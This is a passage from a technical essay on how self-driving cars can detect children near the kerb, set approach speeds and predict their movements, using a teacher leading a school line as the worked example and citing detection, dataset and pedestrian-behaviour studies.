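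Those values can determine whether the car needs to slow down at all. Suppose a person is standing at the kerb, 3.5 metres from the path of a car that is 12 metres away and travelling at 25 mph. If the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, they reach the car's path in 2.5 seconds, and a car that holds its speed is completely past in about 1.5. If they run at 3 metres per second, they get there in 1.2 seconds, and the car hits them at about 13 mph even if it brakes hard after a half-second delay. A system that assumes people at the kerb always walk would not need to slow the car in this case. Under the Austrian draft, it could make that assumption about the teacher but not about her pupils.

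### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest choice is a fixed speed cap, such as 15 mph whenever a child is near the kerb. Anyone with the car's speed records can check it, passengers can understand it, and it works even if the software badly misjudges what the child will do next. But one speed doesn't suit every street. A 15 mph cap is needlessly slow for a child on the far side of a wide verge and too fast for one who might run out three metres ahead. A cap for children also gives no protection when the car mistakes a child for an adult, unless it applies to anyone who might be a child.

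A maximum tolerated impact speed adjusts to the street. The designer decides how fast the car may be going if it hits someone, and works back to an approach speed. If a child appears at distance D and the tolerated impact speed is u, the highest permissible approach speed v satisfies

D = v·t + (v² − u²)/(2a)

which is the earlier stopping-distance formula with u² subtracted, because the car no longer has to lose all its speed. For a child who appears ten metres ahead, the limit was about 20 mph if the car must stop in time. If the designer tolerates an impact at 10 mph, the limit rises only to 21.5 mph. Tolerating an impact at 20 mph raises it to 26 mph. In other words, the car gains less than 2 mph in return for hitting the child at 10. This is a strong reason to set u at zero wherever the car can see far enough.

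The method is also uncomfortable because somebody has to write down an acceptable speed for hitting a child. According to Rule 207 of the Highway Code, a pedestrian hit by a car at 20 mph has a 1 in 20 chance of being killed, and one hit at 40 mph will probably be killed. These figures are for pedestrians in general, so they are a weak basis for a limit meant to protect six-year-olds. Impact speed also doesn't account for all of the harm, since even a slow car can knock a small child over and then run over them.

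Requiring the car to match a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human driver, comes closest to the wording of the British and UN rules. The designer doesn't have to choose a speed for every situation, because the model supplies one, and a regulator can compare the car with the model in the same encounter. But the required caution depends on whose driving the model represents, and a model based on average drivers would hardly slow for children at all.

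The result also depends on when the comparison begins. If a tester starts it when a child runs out, and gives the model the same speed as the car, the test measures only emergency braking. A car that arrived at 25 mph then passes as long as it brakes as well as the model would from that speed, even if a careful driver would have been doing 15. To give credit for slowing in advance, the tester has to start the comparison while the children are still standing at the kerb, and let the model set its own approach speed.

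A designer can combine the methods. For example, they can use the stopping calculation to choose a cap, then use a reference driver to check that a car obeying the cap is at least as careful as a good human driver.

### A worked requirement for the teacher and her line

The requirement below does this for the street described at the start, where the limit is 25 mph. Its numbers are illustrative. No law or standard prescribes these values for children, and a developer would have to justify each one with evidence.

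| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| When it applies | A group that includes at least one child, or someone who may be a child, is waiting within 2 metres of the kerb |
| Approach speed | No more than 10 mph, from 10 metres before the first visible person until the rear of the car is 5 metres beyond the last |
| Side clearance | At least 1.5 metres between the car and the parked cars on the group's side; if there is less room, no more than 5 mph |
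| When to stop | Anyone in the group steps off the kerb, or the teacher signals to the car to stop; the car aims to stop 5 metres short of the group |
| When to move again | Nobody from the group has been in the road for 3 seconds, and the group is all on one side; the car then keeps to 5 mph until it has passed |
| If the group is split | The car waits until the rest have crossed, the teacher waves it on, or nobody has moved for 15 seconds |

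The approach speed is 10 mph because the car can then stop in 3.7 metres, which is short enough to avoid a child who appears from behind a parked car four metres ahead. This is also the Highway Code's recommended speed for passing a horse. The clearance is measured from the parked cars, not the kerb, because a hidden child first comes into view at the outer edge of a parked car.

At 10 mph, there is still a stretch of nearly a metre and a half in which the front of the car could hit a running child, at anything up to that speed. Passing at 5 mph would reduce the stretch to about 36 centimetres. If the line and the margins on either side of it add up to 25 metres, the car covers them in 2.2 seconds at 25 mph, 5.6 seconds at 10 mph and 11.2 seconds at 5 mph. Someone who takes the German wording seriously might well choose 5 mph, since a delay of about six more seconds is small compared with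 the benefit of removing three-quarters of the stretch.

The car does not stop for a group that is only waiting. If it did, it might bring ten children into the road in front of an oncoming driver who has not stopped, and the car cannot control that driver. The requirement therefore leaves the teacher to decide when to cross, although many careful drivers would stop for the class and a designer could reasonably require the car to do the same. If she steps out when the car is 12 metres away, it can brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and still stop nearly five metres short of her. If she steps out later, it has to brake harder and stops closer to her.

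Moving again is harder to specify than stopping, because the car does not know how many children there are. It may have seen only six of the ten, so it cannot rely on counting them as they cross. The three-second wait allows for a child walking at 1.2 metres per second up to 3.6 metres behind the one in front. A child who stops to pick up a glove could fall further behind, so the car sets off at only 5 mph. Without the condition about split groups, the car could drive between the two halves of a class, and a child left behind might run to catch up. The 15-second limit keeps the car from blocking the street indefinitely when some of the children are not going to cross.

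A tester could check all of this on a closed track with dummies, a speed record and a tape measure. The hard part for the car is recognising the children early enough. To slow to 10 mph by the time it is ten metres from the teacher, it needs 26 metres of gentle braking, plus nearly 6 metres for its response delay. It must therefore recognise from about 42 metres away that the people at the kerb include children, even though a parked car hides some of them.

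## Recognising children, groups and the people in charge of them

To recognise the children in the teacher's line from 42 metres away, the car has to detect that somebody is there and then classify that person as a child or an adult. It can fail at either task, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Telling a child from an adult

A camera-based detector is a neural network trained on street photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. In a new image, it draws boxes, gives each a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold the developer sets. A lidar detector does much the same in three dimensions, using the points where laser pulses bounced off something.

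Cameras and lidars both collect less data on a person who is small or far away. In an image from a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a person of height H at distance D is f·H/D pixels tall. With f = 2,000, a six-year-old at 42 metres is 55 pixels tall and a 1.75-metre adult is 83. At the same distance, a lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.3 degrees apart vertically would get roughly 10 points back from the child and 24 from the adult. Doubling the distance would cut the number of lidar points to a quarter.

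Lidar and cameras have different weaknesses. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, scored detectors on a scale where 100 is perfect. For pedestrians, a lidar detector scored 59.7 and a camera-only detector 37.0. For traffic cones, which are smaller than almost any child on foot, the lidar detector scored 30.8 and the camera-only detector 48.7. At night, scores across all types of object fell by 36% for the lidar detector and by 55% and 58% for two camera detectors, although the dataset has few objects at night. Newer detectors do better, but cameras, unlike lidar, still depend on outside light.

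Height is the most direct way to tell a child from an adult. Because lidar measures distance, the car can convert a figure's height in the image into metres. The lidar points alone give only a rough height, because at 42 metres, pulses 0.3 degrees apart are 22 centimetres apart vertically, and the top of the head could be up to 22 centimetres above the highest point. Even that rough height is enough to separate a six-year-old from nearly all adults, but not a twelve-year-old, who is typically about 1.5 metres tall. Mistakes about twelve-year-olds probably matter less, since twelve-year-olds crossed much more safely than six-year-olds in the Iowa simulator.

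A car can use body proportions to tell a child from an adult without knowing how far away they are. A six-year-old is about six heads tall and an adult about seven and a half. But at 42 metres the child's head is only 9 pixels high in the image and the adult's 11, and an error of one pixel in each can make the two ratios nearly equal. Gait is another clue, because shorter legs swing faster and a child takes more steps per second, but it doesn't help with children who are standing still in a line. Developers can train systems to use either clue with Waymo's public dataset, which marks up to 14 points on the body, such as shoulders, knees and ankles, for 172,600 figures in camera images and 10,000 in lidar data.

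A developer can also skip these measurements and train a network on pictures labelled "child" and "adult", which learns the useful differences itself. This requires many pictures of children.

### How few children the datasets contain

nuScenes does label children separately from adults, but its official detection test merges both, along with construction workers and police officers, into a single class called "pedestrian". A research team competing in that test gains nothing by telling a child from an adult. The test ignores pushchairs and wheelchairs altogether.

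Two smaller datasets, JAAD and PIE, are mainly for predicting whether pedestrians will cross, and their labels include broad age groups. JAAD has 346 video clips taken from 240 hours of driving, according to the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), so it would be a small sample of children even if every clip showed one. PIE has no night-time footage, according to *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025).

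The best count of children comes from Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*. Their annotators labelled about 90,000 people in six widely used datasets, choosing those who appeared large enough in the image to judge. The last column below is approximate because it applies the published percentages to the number of people they planned to label in each dataset.

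| Dataset | Labelled as a child | Age unknown | Approximate number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71% | 4.13% | 27 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32% | 1.40% | 19 |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 5.85% | 140 |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32% | 3.20% | 554 |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 3.64% | 94 |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 2.72% | 238 |

That is a little over 1,000 children in all, or about 1% of the people. In every dataset, the annotators marked more people as "unknown" than as children. Their instructions were to choose "kid" only for someone clearly distinguishable, up to about 12 years old, and noticeably smaller than an adult. So they probably marked some children as unknown and some older children as adults.

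Five annotators labelled the same sample of several thousand people so that Fernández Llorca and colleagues could measure how well they agreed. On age they agreed 94.7% of the time, but since nearly everyone is an adult, chance alone would produce agreement of 90.9%. The usual statistic for this, kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (94.7 − 90.9)/(100 − 90.9), or about 0.42. Among people whom no annotator marked as unknown, the five agreed unanimously on 5,302 and disagreed on 50. If 1% of the sample were children, there were only about 50 children in it, so the disagreements could involve a large share of them.

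A developer can deliberately collect more images of children, as *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) did. Its dataset has separate classes for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. However, the class for children covers ages 1 to 16, so a network trained on it has to learn to put toddlers in the same class as sixteen-year-olds who are as tall as adults. A boundary at around 12 would be more useful for deciding how much a car should slow down.

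### Whether detectors miss children more often

Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. The most thorough later test is *Bias Behind the Wheel* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023). They ran eight pre-trained detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Four detectors were designed for pedestrians, and four were general ones that also find cars and other objects. Two annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing in front of them. A person counted as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box was more than 50% of the area the two boxes covered together.

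On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. All eight missed significantly more children than adults. The average gaps between men and women and between people with light and dark skin were about one percentage point or less.

The detectors behind this average differed widely. The pedestrian-specific ones missed between a third and nearly half of the adults, too many for them to be useful in a car. Faster RCNN, one of the two best, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. That gap of 20.9 percentage points is slightly larger than the average gap, but the ratio is much larger than average, with children missed about five times as often as adults.

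The detectors did worse at night, missing an average of 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared at night, so the night figure for children is much less certain than the overall one.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small in the image. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they didn't test this explanation by comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels. If size were all that mattered, a detector would miss an adult at 64 metres as often as a six-year-old at 42 metres, and a sharper camera would solve the problem. If children's shapes, clothes or movements also matter, developers need more pictures of children to train detectors.

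Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between adults and children in the test images distorted the comparison. They repeated it with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. But they did not retrain the detectors, so the check cannot show whether a shortage of children in the training data causes the gap.

These figures don't show how often a self-driving car would fail to detect a child, because the test used single photographs. A car captures many images of the same child and usually has lidar too. If each of five frames had an independent 26% chance of missing the child, the chance of missing the child in all five would be about 0.1%. The frames aren't independent, though, because whatever made the child hard to detect in the first is likely to be there in the second. Commercial developers also use their own detectors and data. Of the detectors tested, YOLOX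 has the closest link to a commercial developer, as it belongs to a family of detectors used in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. YOLOX missed 42.5% of children and 12.6% of adults.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested how pose affects detection in five pedestrian-specific detectors and three versions of the newer YOLOv12. The detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, their elbows straight or their side to the camera, and hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body. These results suggest that the children in the teacher's line would be harder to detect, since they wait to cross with their legs together and face the road, which puts them side-on to an approaching car, and parked cars hide their legs. The study did not compare ages, so it does not show how much of the gap between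 children and adults remains in detectors from 2025.

### Cruise's internal concerns

In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi business. According to TheStreet's summary of the report, *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the documents described cars that had trouble recognising children in certain situations and might drive too fast near them. Cruise also lacked data on situations involving children. One safety assessment based on simulations concluded that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child."

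A Cruise spokesperson told TheStreet that the report was "misrepresenting" the company's practices. Gizmodo Australia's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) quotes the company's reply that its cars had done better than a human benchmark in tests of critical collision avoidance involving children.

The reply and the documents could both be accurate. A test of critical collision avoidance measures what the car does once a collision is near, while the documents also concern whether the car recognises a child beforehand and how fast it approaches. Beating human drivers would not show that the car approaches slowly enough, given how little the drivers in Auckland slowed. Cruise also deserves credit for the fact that its staff wrote the problem down, as a company with no such documents may not have looked for it.

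The US road safety agency was already investigating whether Cruise's cars "may not be exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway", according to its letter to the company (NHTSA, 2023). 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* describes a video in which a Cruise car accelerates into a crossing while two women and two children are walking across it. Poor recognition of children cannot fully explain this, because the car should have stopped for the women.

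### Cues beyond the single figure

A driver can recognise a waiting school class without seeing every child clearly. Several small people stand close together, roughly evenly spaced and facing the same way, with a taller person at one end. The time may also be a clue, such as a quarter to nine on a weekday, as may a school sign up the road. Each cue is weak on its own, but a self-driving car can combine them when no single figure is clear enough to classify.

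Engineers can write rules by hand, for instance that three or more people under 1.4 metres tall, within two metres of each other and near an adult, count as a school class. Anyone can read and test such a rule, but it fails in predictable ways, such as when a parked car hides all but two of the children. A rule can also use only the objects that the detector recognises, and the 23 types of object in nuScenes include neither a crossing guard nor a ball. A ball rolling into the road would at best be labelled "debris", which the official nuScenes test ignores, so the prediction software could not allow for a child running after it.

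Hand-written rules work best for standard signals. A British school crossing patrol carries a sign with a fixed shape and wording, which a detector can learn to recognise from a few thousand pictures. Cars can still fail to respond to standard signals, and some self-driving cars have driven past school buses that were showing their stop signals. A teacher in charge of a group is even harder to recognise because she has no uniform or sign, so the car can identify her only from where she stands and what she does.

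The example requirement for this street lets the adult leading the class stop the car or wave it on, so the car has to interpret her gestures. She might also raise a hand just to count heads. If the car stops by mistake, it loses a few seconds, but if it moves off by mistake, it may drive into the class. A developer should therefore make the car stop even on weak evidence that she is signalling it to, and move off only on strong evidence that she is waving it on.

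With map data, the car can know where the schools are, when lessons end and which days are holidays, so it can slow before it sees any children, even if fog or a lorry blocks its view. But the map covers only the places where children usually are, so it cannot help with a class outside a museum. An out-of-date calendar would also make the car slow when a school is empty or fail to slow when children are there.

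### What vision-language models can do

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. It has been trained on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, so it may be able to recognise a school trip without anyone writing a rule for it. In principle this makes it good at interpreting unusual scenes, where hand-written rules and maps fail.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models could predict where people would look when searching a picture, even when the target was absent. A car might use this to pay more attention to the gap between two parked cars, but the paper notes that the idea still needs testing on moving scenes. Looking in the right place is also not enough, since the Israeli drivers looked at hazards and did not respond.

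*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh and three models. For each photograph, the model had to decide whether there was a hazard, which of twelve categories it belonged to, whether the danger was immediate or latent, how severe it was and what a defensive driver should do. A latent hazard is one that has not yet become an immediate threat, such as a pedestrian partly hidden behind a vehicle.

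The three models correctly judged whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the photographs, but a program that always answered "yes" would have been right in 89.0%. They chose the right category in 27.6% to 38.2% of cases. They got the timing right in only 1.6% to 12.4%, while a program that always answered "latent" would have been right in 80.8%. The model with the best overall score for severity recognised none of the 58 most severe cases.

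The timing result matters most for a car approaching children, because it separates cases where the car should slow down early from cases where it must brake immediately. Without that distinction, the car would either brake hard for children who are only waiting or drive past them at full speed.

These models were small and freely available, with roughly eight billion parameters or fewer, and Al Maruf and colleagues ran two of them in compressed form to fit their hardware. A larger model, or one trained on driving, might do much better. The correct answers are also partly a matter of opinion, since one of four students labelled each photograph and two of them reviewed the whole set. A single photograph also doesn't show movement. Even so, a developer could not assume that a model that can describe a street can also judge what is dangerous about it.

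A model that describes the danger correctly may still not make the car drive better. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that driving tests for these models usually check whether the description or reasoning is right, and seldom whether the car then brakes or gives way more safely. *VLM-VPI* (2026) says that current automated systems brake the same way for everyone, without adapting to the erratic movements of children or the slower reactions of older people, and proposes a vision-language system to fix this. This criticism is based on published research, and commercial developers may do more than they publish.

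Models that learn from human material may also pick up human biases. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether general-purpose models reproduce drivers' known racial and gender biases in giving way to pedestrians, and it reports that they can. If so, a model might also learn drivers' habit of not slowing for children.

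Large models are also slow. If one takes a second to answer, a car at 25 mph travels another 11 metres, so it has to take the picture from 53 metres away instead of 42. At 53 metres, the six-year-old is only 43 pixels tall. A one-second delay is too long for emergency braking but acceptable for noticing a waiting class early. A sensible design might use the map to prepare, hand-written rules for standard signals, and a vision-language model to suggest reasons for caution that the rules missed. The model should be able to slow the car but never to prevent another part of the system from slowing it.

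### How sure the car has to be

Whatever cues the software uses, it estimates the probability that a figure is a child, and the developer has to decide how high this must be before the car acts on it. The two possible errors are not equally bad, so 50% would be the wrong threshold.

Let p be the probability that the figure is a child. Let the cost of slowing needlessly for an adult be 1, and the cost of treating a child as an adult be k. Treating the figure as an adult has an expected cost of k·p, and treating it as a child has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should treat the figure as a child when

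k·p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(k + 1)

If missing a child is 50 times as bad as slowing needlessly, the car should slow whenever the probability that the figure is a child is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore slow even when it is 97% sure that the figure is an adult.

Because the threshold is so low, scene cues can easily decide whether the car should slow. If 1% of pedestrians are children, as in the datasets, then with no other information the probability that a pedestrian is a child falls just short of the threshold. Now suppose the car is near a school at home time, where it is ten times as likely to meet a given child as a given adult. The odds that the pedestrian is a child rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, so the car should slow. Multiplying the odds again for each further cue would overstate the probability, because cues such as a school sign and a line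 of small people tend to occur together.

Treating a missed child as 50 times as bad as a needless slowdown needs more justification than it usually gets. Missing a child is on average far less serious than hitting one, since nearly all the children a car passes stay on the pavement. Suppose one missed child in 100,000 runs out and is hit by a car doing 25 mph that would have avoided them at 10 mph. A ratio of 50 then makes hitting a child as bad as five million needless slowdowns. At about 3.4 seconds for each slowdown to 10 mph, that adds up to about 200 days of delay for one passenger, and most people would consider a child's life worth far more than that.

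If hitting a child is a hundred times worse than this, k is 5,000 and the threshold falls to 0.02%. Hardly any software could be that sure that a distant figure is an adult, so the car would slow for almost everybody at the kerb, adult or child. A higher threshold may be justified, because the delay also affects everyone in the cars behind, which lowers k, and because the one in 100,000 is a guess that could be too high. But the calculation suggests that 2% is closer to the upper limit for a threshold than to the lower.

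A low threshold also requires the probabilities to be accurate. If the software gives a group of figures a 2% chance each of being a child, about two in a hundred should be children. A tester who wants to see 50 such children needs about 2,500 correctly labelled figures with that score, but human annotators tend to mark these figures as "unknown".

Lowering this threshold does not help when the detector has missed the child altogether. To detect more of these children, the developer has to lower the minimum confidence score at which the detector keeps a detection, which produces more false alarms. Using two confidence levels can help. A low-confidence detection near the kerb might be enough for the car to slow down, while emergency braking requires higher confidence because it could cause a collision from behind.

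### Costumes, pushchairs and short adults

Google's Halloween exercise, which Korosec reported in 2015, addressed the difficulty of recognising children in costume. A costume can hide the arms and legs and change the body's proportions, and a 30-centimetre witch's hat makes a six-year-old as tall as a short adult. At dusk on 31 October, the date is a better guide than outline to whether a pedestrian is a child, so the car could treat every pedestrian on a residential street as a child for the evening.

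A child in a pushchair is also hard to recognise, because the car may detect only the adult behind it. The pushchair enters the road about a metre ahead of that adult, so a car that measures its distance to the adult will overestimate how much room it has. The official nuScenes test ignores pushchairs, so a detector built to score well on it may not report them at all. Developers should have the car treat a pushchair as a child even if no child is visible in it.

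The opposite error, treating a short adult as a child, does the adult no harm and delays the passengers by a few seconds. The same is true of treating people of unclear age as children. If a car did this for everyone the BDD100K annotators marked as "unknown", the share of pedestrians it counted as children would rise from 0.9% to 4.6%. With ten unrelated people in view, there would be a 37% chance that at least one counted as a child. This would slow the car much of the time on a busy shopping street, which is a reason to apply the rule only to people close to the kerb.

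The car's estimate of whether a figure is a child will also change from moment to moment, as the figure turns round or passes behind a van. If the software drops the label "child" whenever the probability dips below the threshold, the car may speed up just as the child disappears from view. The software should keep the label until a clear view shows that the figure is an adult, and should treat a child who has disappeared behind the van as still there.

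## Predicting what a child or a line of children will do

Once the car has labelled the people at the kerb, its software has to predict what they will do. Engineers have two main ways to do this. A learned model gives several likely paths, with a probability for each. A reachable set contains every place a person could physically reach within a given time, however unlikely they are to go there.

### Likely paths

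Developers build a learned model by training a neural network on recordings of people moving through traffic. The network receives a person's positions over the last second or so, often with camera images, and produces perhaps six paths for the next few seconds. For a child standing at the kerb, it might assign a probability of 90% to staying put, 7% to walking across and 3% to walking along the pavement. Training adjusts the network so that its paths come closer, on average, to those people took in the recordings.

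The review *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the different movements of children and adults as an example of what such a model has to work out from context. A model that has no information about age, or has seen too few children to use it, can only learn an average. If a proportion p of pedestrians are children, and children and adults near the road suddenly run into it with probabilities r₁ and r₂, that average is

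p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂

Suppose a child runs out in one encounter in 500 and an adult in one in 10,000. If 1% of pedestrians are children, as in the public datasets, the average across all pedestrians is about one in 8,400. A model that predicts this average for everyone underestimates the chance that a child will run out by a factor of about 17.

Age labels alone would not fix this. On the same assumption, the thousand or so children that Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted in six datasets would supply about two runs. Missing both would barely raise a network's average error, and even if the network learned from them, a path with a probability of one in 500 would probably not be among the six it produces. A developer can collect or simulate more runs, or set a minimum probability of running for anyone who may be a child. If a figure's age is uncertain, the formula still works, with p as the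 probability that the figure is a child. At 9%, the earlier estimate for a pedestrian near a school at home time, the chance of a run is about one in 3,700.

### How far a child can get

A reachable set depends on physical limits instead of frequencies. If a person accelerates from standing at a rate a up to a top speed v, the distance they have covered after t seconds, once they are at top speed, is

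d = v·t − v²/(2a)

On open ground, the reachable set is a circle of this radius around the person.

Tomasch, Hoschopf and colleagues (2025), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, timed 93 Austrian children aged six to ten who were told to run as they normally would on a road. Six-year-olds averaged about 2.7 metres per second, and nine- and ten-year-olds about 3.2. The fastest six-year-old reached 3.6, and the fastest child overall reached 4.3. The true speeds were probably higher, because many of the children were still accelerating as they passed the timing beams.

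Children walk about as fast as adults. *Analysis of Children's Traffic Behaviour at Signalized Crosswalks* (Deluka-Tibljaš, Šurdonja and Ištoka Otković, 2021) covers 600 filmed crossings by children aged about 5 to 15 in two Croatian cities. Children crossing alone averaged 1.43 metres per second in Osijek and 1.71 in Rijeka, where some of the lights allowed less time. In earlier studies cited in the paper, pedestrians who were not elderly averaged 1.35 to 1.51 metres per second.

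When a child standing in full view starts to run, acceleration matters as well as speed, as Vaughan and Bain (2000) point out in *Acceleration and Speeds of Young Pedestrians*. The table below assumes that everyone accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and that the adult runner can cover 100 metres in 17 seconds.

| Pedestrian | Top speed | Distance in one second, already at top speed | Distance in one second, from standing |
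|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Average six-year-old running | 2.7 m/s | 2.7 m | 1.5 m |
| Average nine- or ten-year-old running | 3.2 m/s | 3.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Fastest six-year-old running | 3.6 m/s | 3.6 m | 1.5 m |
| Adult running | 5.9 m/s | 5.9 m | 1.5 m |

In an earlier example, a person ran at 3 metres per second from the first step, covering 3.5 metres into the path of a car 12 metres away. From a standing start, the run takes 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, and by then a car that holds 25 mph has just passed. But a child who was already running behind the parked cars comes out at full speed, so the shorter time applies.

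Reachable sets grow quickly. After three seconds, the fastest six-year-old could be 8.6 metres from where they stood, which is more than the width of a typical two-lane street. A car that had to stay out of every such set could not drive past anyone on the pavement. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes this problem at a zebra crossing, where the conventional set for one pedestrian prevents two self-driving cars from proceeding. Its method identifies what the pedestrian is doing and computes a smaller set from recordings of people behaving the same way. The smaller set is only as reliable as the recordings. If nearly everyone recorded standing at a kerb was an adult who stayed there or walked, a child's sprint from standing could fall outside the set, and the car would treat it as impossible.

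Physical limits also give the wrong ranking, since an adult can run farther than a six-year-old and so has a larger reachable set. Adults are safer because they are less likely to run, so a developer has to add an assumption about behaviour. One way is to compute the full set and remove the parts a person could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for cars on a road with a no-passing sign, and *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* lists a 2018 method by Koschi and colleagues that uses traffic rules to predict pedestrians' movements. The Austrian draft's principle fits this approach well, since the software could remove the road from an adult's set while the car has priority but leave it in the set of anyone who may be a child.

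A child who is running towards the kerb with less than about two metres to go will probably enter the road, even if they have seen the car and want to stop. In the Austrian tests, running children travelled 1.7 to 1.8 metres on average between hearing a signal and stopping, while walking children travelled about half a metre. One seven-year-old ran on for 4.1 metres. These children were expecting a signal and had no traffic or friends to distract them, so stopping distances in the street could well be longer. Tomasch and colleagues tested no adults, so their figures don't show how much of the stopping distance is due to age.

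### Predicting whether someone will cross

Many researchers try to predict only whether a person will cross, which is simpler than predicting a path. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), for example, uses about half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. That is useful for emergency braking, but slowing gently from 25 mph to 10 mph takes nearly four seconds, including the response delay, so a car that waited for this prediction would start slowing too late.

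*TrajFusionNet+* uses JAAD and PIE, the two datasets with broad age labels. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), most of the pedestrians in JAAD are crossing or about to cross, so it gives a model few examples of people who stay at the kerb. PIE has more people who don't cross than who do, and it records separately whether someone wanted to cross and whether they did. That distinction is useful for modelling children waiting behind a teacher, who want to cross but are standing still.

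Extra information about the scene seems to improve predictions. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) describes each encounter by the pedestrian's behaviour and position, the surroundings and the car's motion, and its predictions on both datasets improved as it used more of this information. Age might help in the same way, but a model should not assume that children are always more likely to cross. *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* fitted separate models for children, middle-aged adults and elderly people. Middle-aged adults were almost certain to cross when the nearest car was more than 75 metres away, and elderly people when it was more than 95 metres away. The children's results appear to lie between the two, so they generally wanted more room than middle-aged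 adults. Children may differ from adults in occasionally making a bad choice, which an average would not show.

*VLM-VPI*, the vision-language system that estimates age, provides the most direct test of intention prediction by age group. On 24 real clips from PIE, it correctly predicted whether the pedestrian would give way to the car in six of eight cases with children, all eight with adults and seven of eight with elderly people. With so few clips, the difference between children and adults could easily be chance. In simulation, 40 children crossed in front of the car, and the system failed to predict three of the crossings. These three children stood still and then set off within 0.3 seconds, and a careful driver allows for such sudden runs in advance.

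The same paper reports a large benefit from adjusting the car's braking to the pedestrian's age. When the car began each stage of braking 40% farther away for children than for adults, simulated encounters with children that came within two seconds of a collision fell from ten to four out of 60. But the simulated children followed the simulator's standard walking program, so the gain comes from braking earlier and is little evidence of how well the system would predict real children. Oddly, with identical braking distances, children had ten of these close encounters and adults only two. The system uses its models only when the pedestrian is within 15 metres, barely more than the 14.5 metres a car needs to stop from 25 mph.

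Reversals are especially hard to predict. *VLM-VPI* was right in 10 of 14 simulated cases with contradictory cues, such as false starts and changes of direction. A child who has just crossed may turn back for a dropped glove or a friend, so a car should not plan to pass close behind them. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, cite evidence that younger pedestrians behave more variably than older ones, which suggests that a car should treat a reversal as more likely when the pedestrian is a child.

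### The line behind the teacher

The children in the line do not decide independently whether to step into the road. Suppose the teacher has a 20% chance of stepping out in the next few seconds. If she does, each of her ten children has a 95% chance of following, and if she doesn't, each has a 1% chance of stepping out anyway. Each child therefore has about a 20% chance of entering the road.

A model that treats the ten children as independent would put the chance of at least one entering the road at 89%. The correct figure is 28%, because usually either nearly all of them go or all of them stay. So before the teacher moves, the model overestimates the risk, and the car may stop for a class that is only waiting. Once she steps off the kerb, each child's chance of entering rises to 95%. A model based only on each child's own movement would keep the chance at 20% for a child who is standing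 still, and the car may set off before the last children have started.

Observations of families support the idea that children follow adults, though less regularly than this. Cloutier, Rafiei and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of Child Pedestrian Rule Compliance at Crosswalks around Parks*, watched 731 children at 17 crossings in Montreal, most of them with an adult. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for who started the crossing, but in both, the adult and child set off together about half the time, the adult led in roughly 35% to 40% of cases, and the child led in about one in ten. Children were less likely to look at the traffic when the adult led, and their pace was less regular when they led themselves. About one in seven of the accompanied children was out of the adult's reach. A teacher with ten children can hold hands with at most two of them.

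Children also walk more slowly in groups than alone. In Croatia, children crossing in groups of three or more averaged 1.04 metres per second in Osijek and 1.23 in Rijeka, compared with 1.43 and 1.71 for children alone. At the Osijek group speed, if the ten children walk in single file a metre apart, the last one steps into a seven-metre road nearly ten seconds after the teacher. The group is in the road for more than 16 seconds in total, compared with five seconds for an adult walking alone.

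The last child may not keep to that speed. A six-year-old who has fallen four metres behind and runs at 2.7 metres per second takes about two and a half seconds to catch up, covering 6.6 metres. A model that assumes the child moves at the line's pace would predict 2.6 metres. The developer should therefore include a running path for anyone who has a gap in front of them, and assign it a higher probability as the gap widens.

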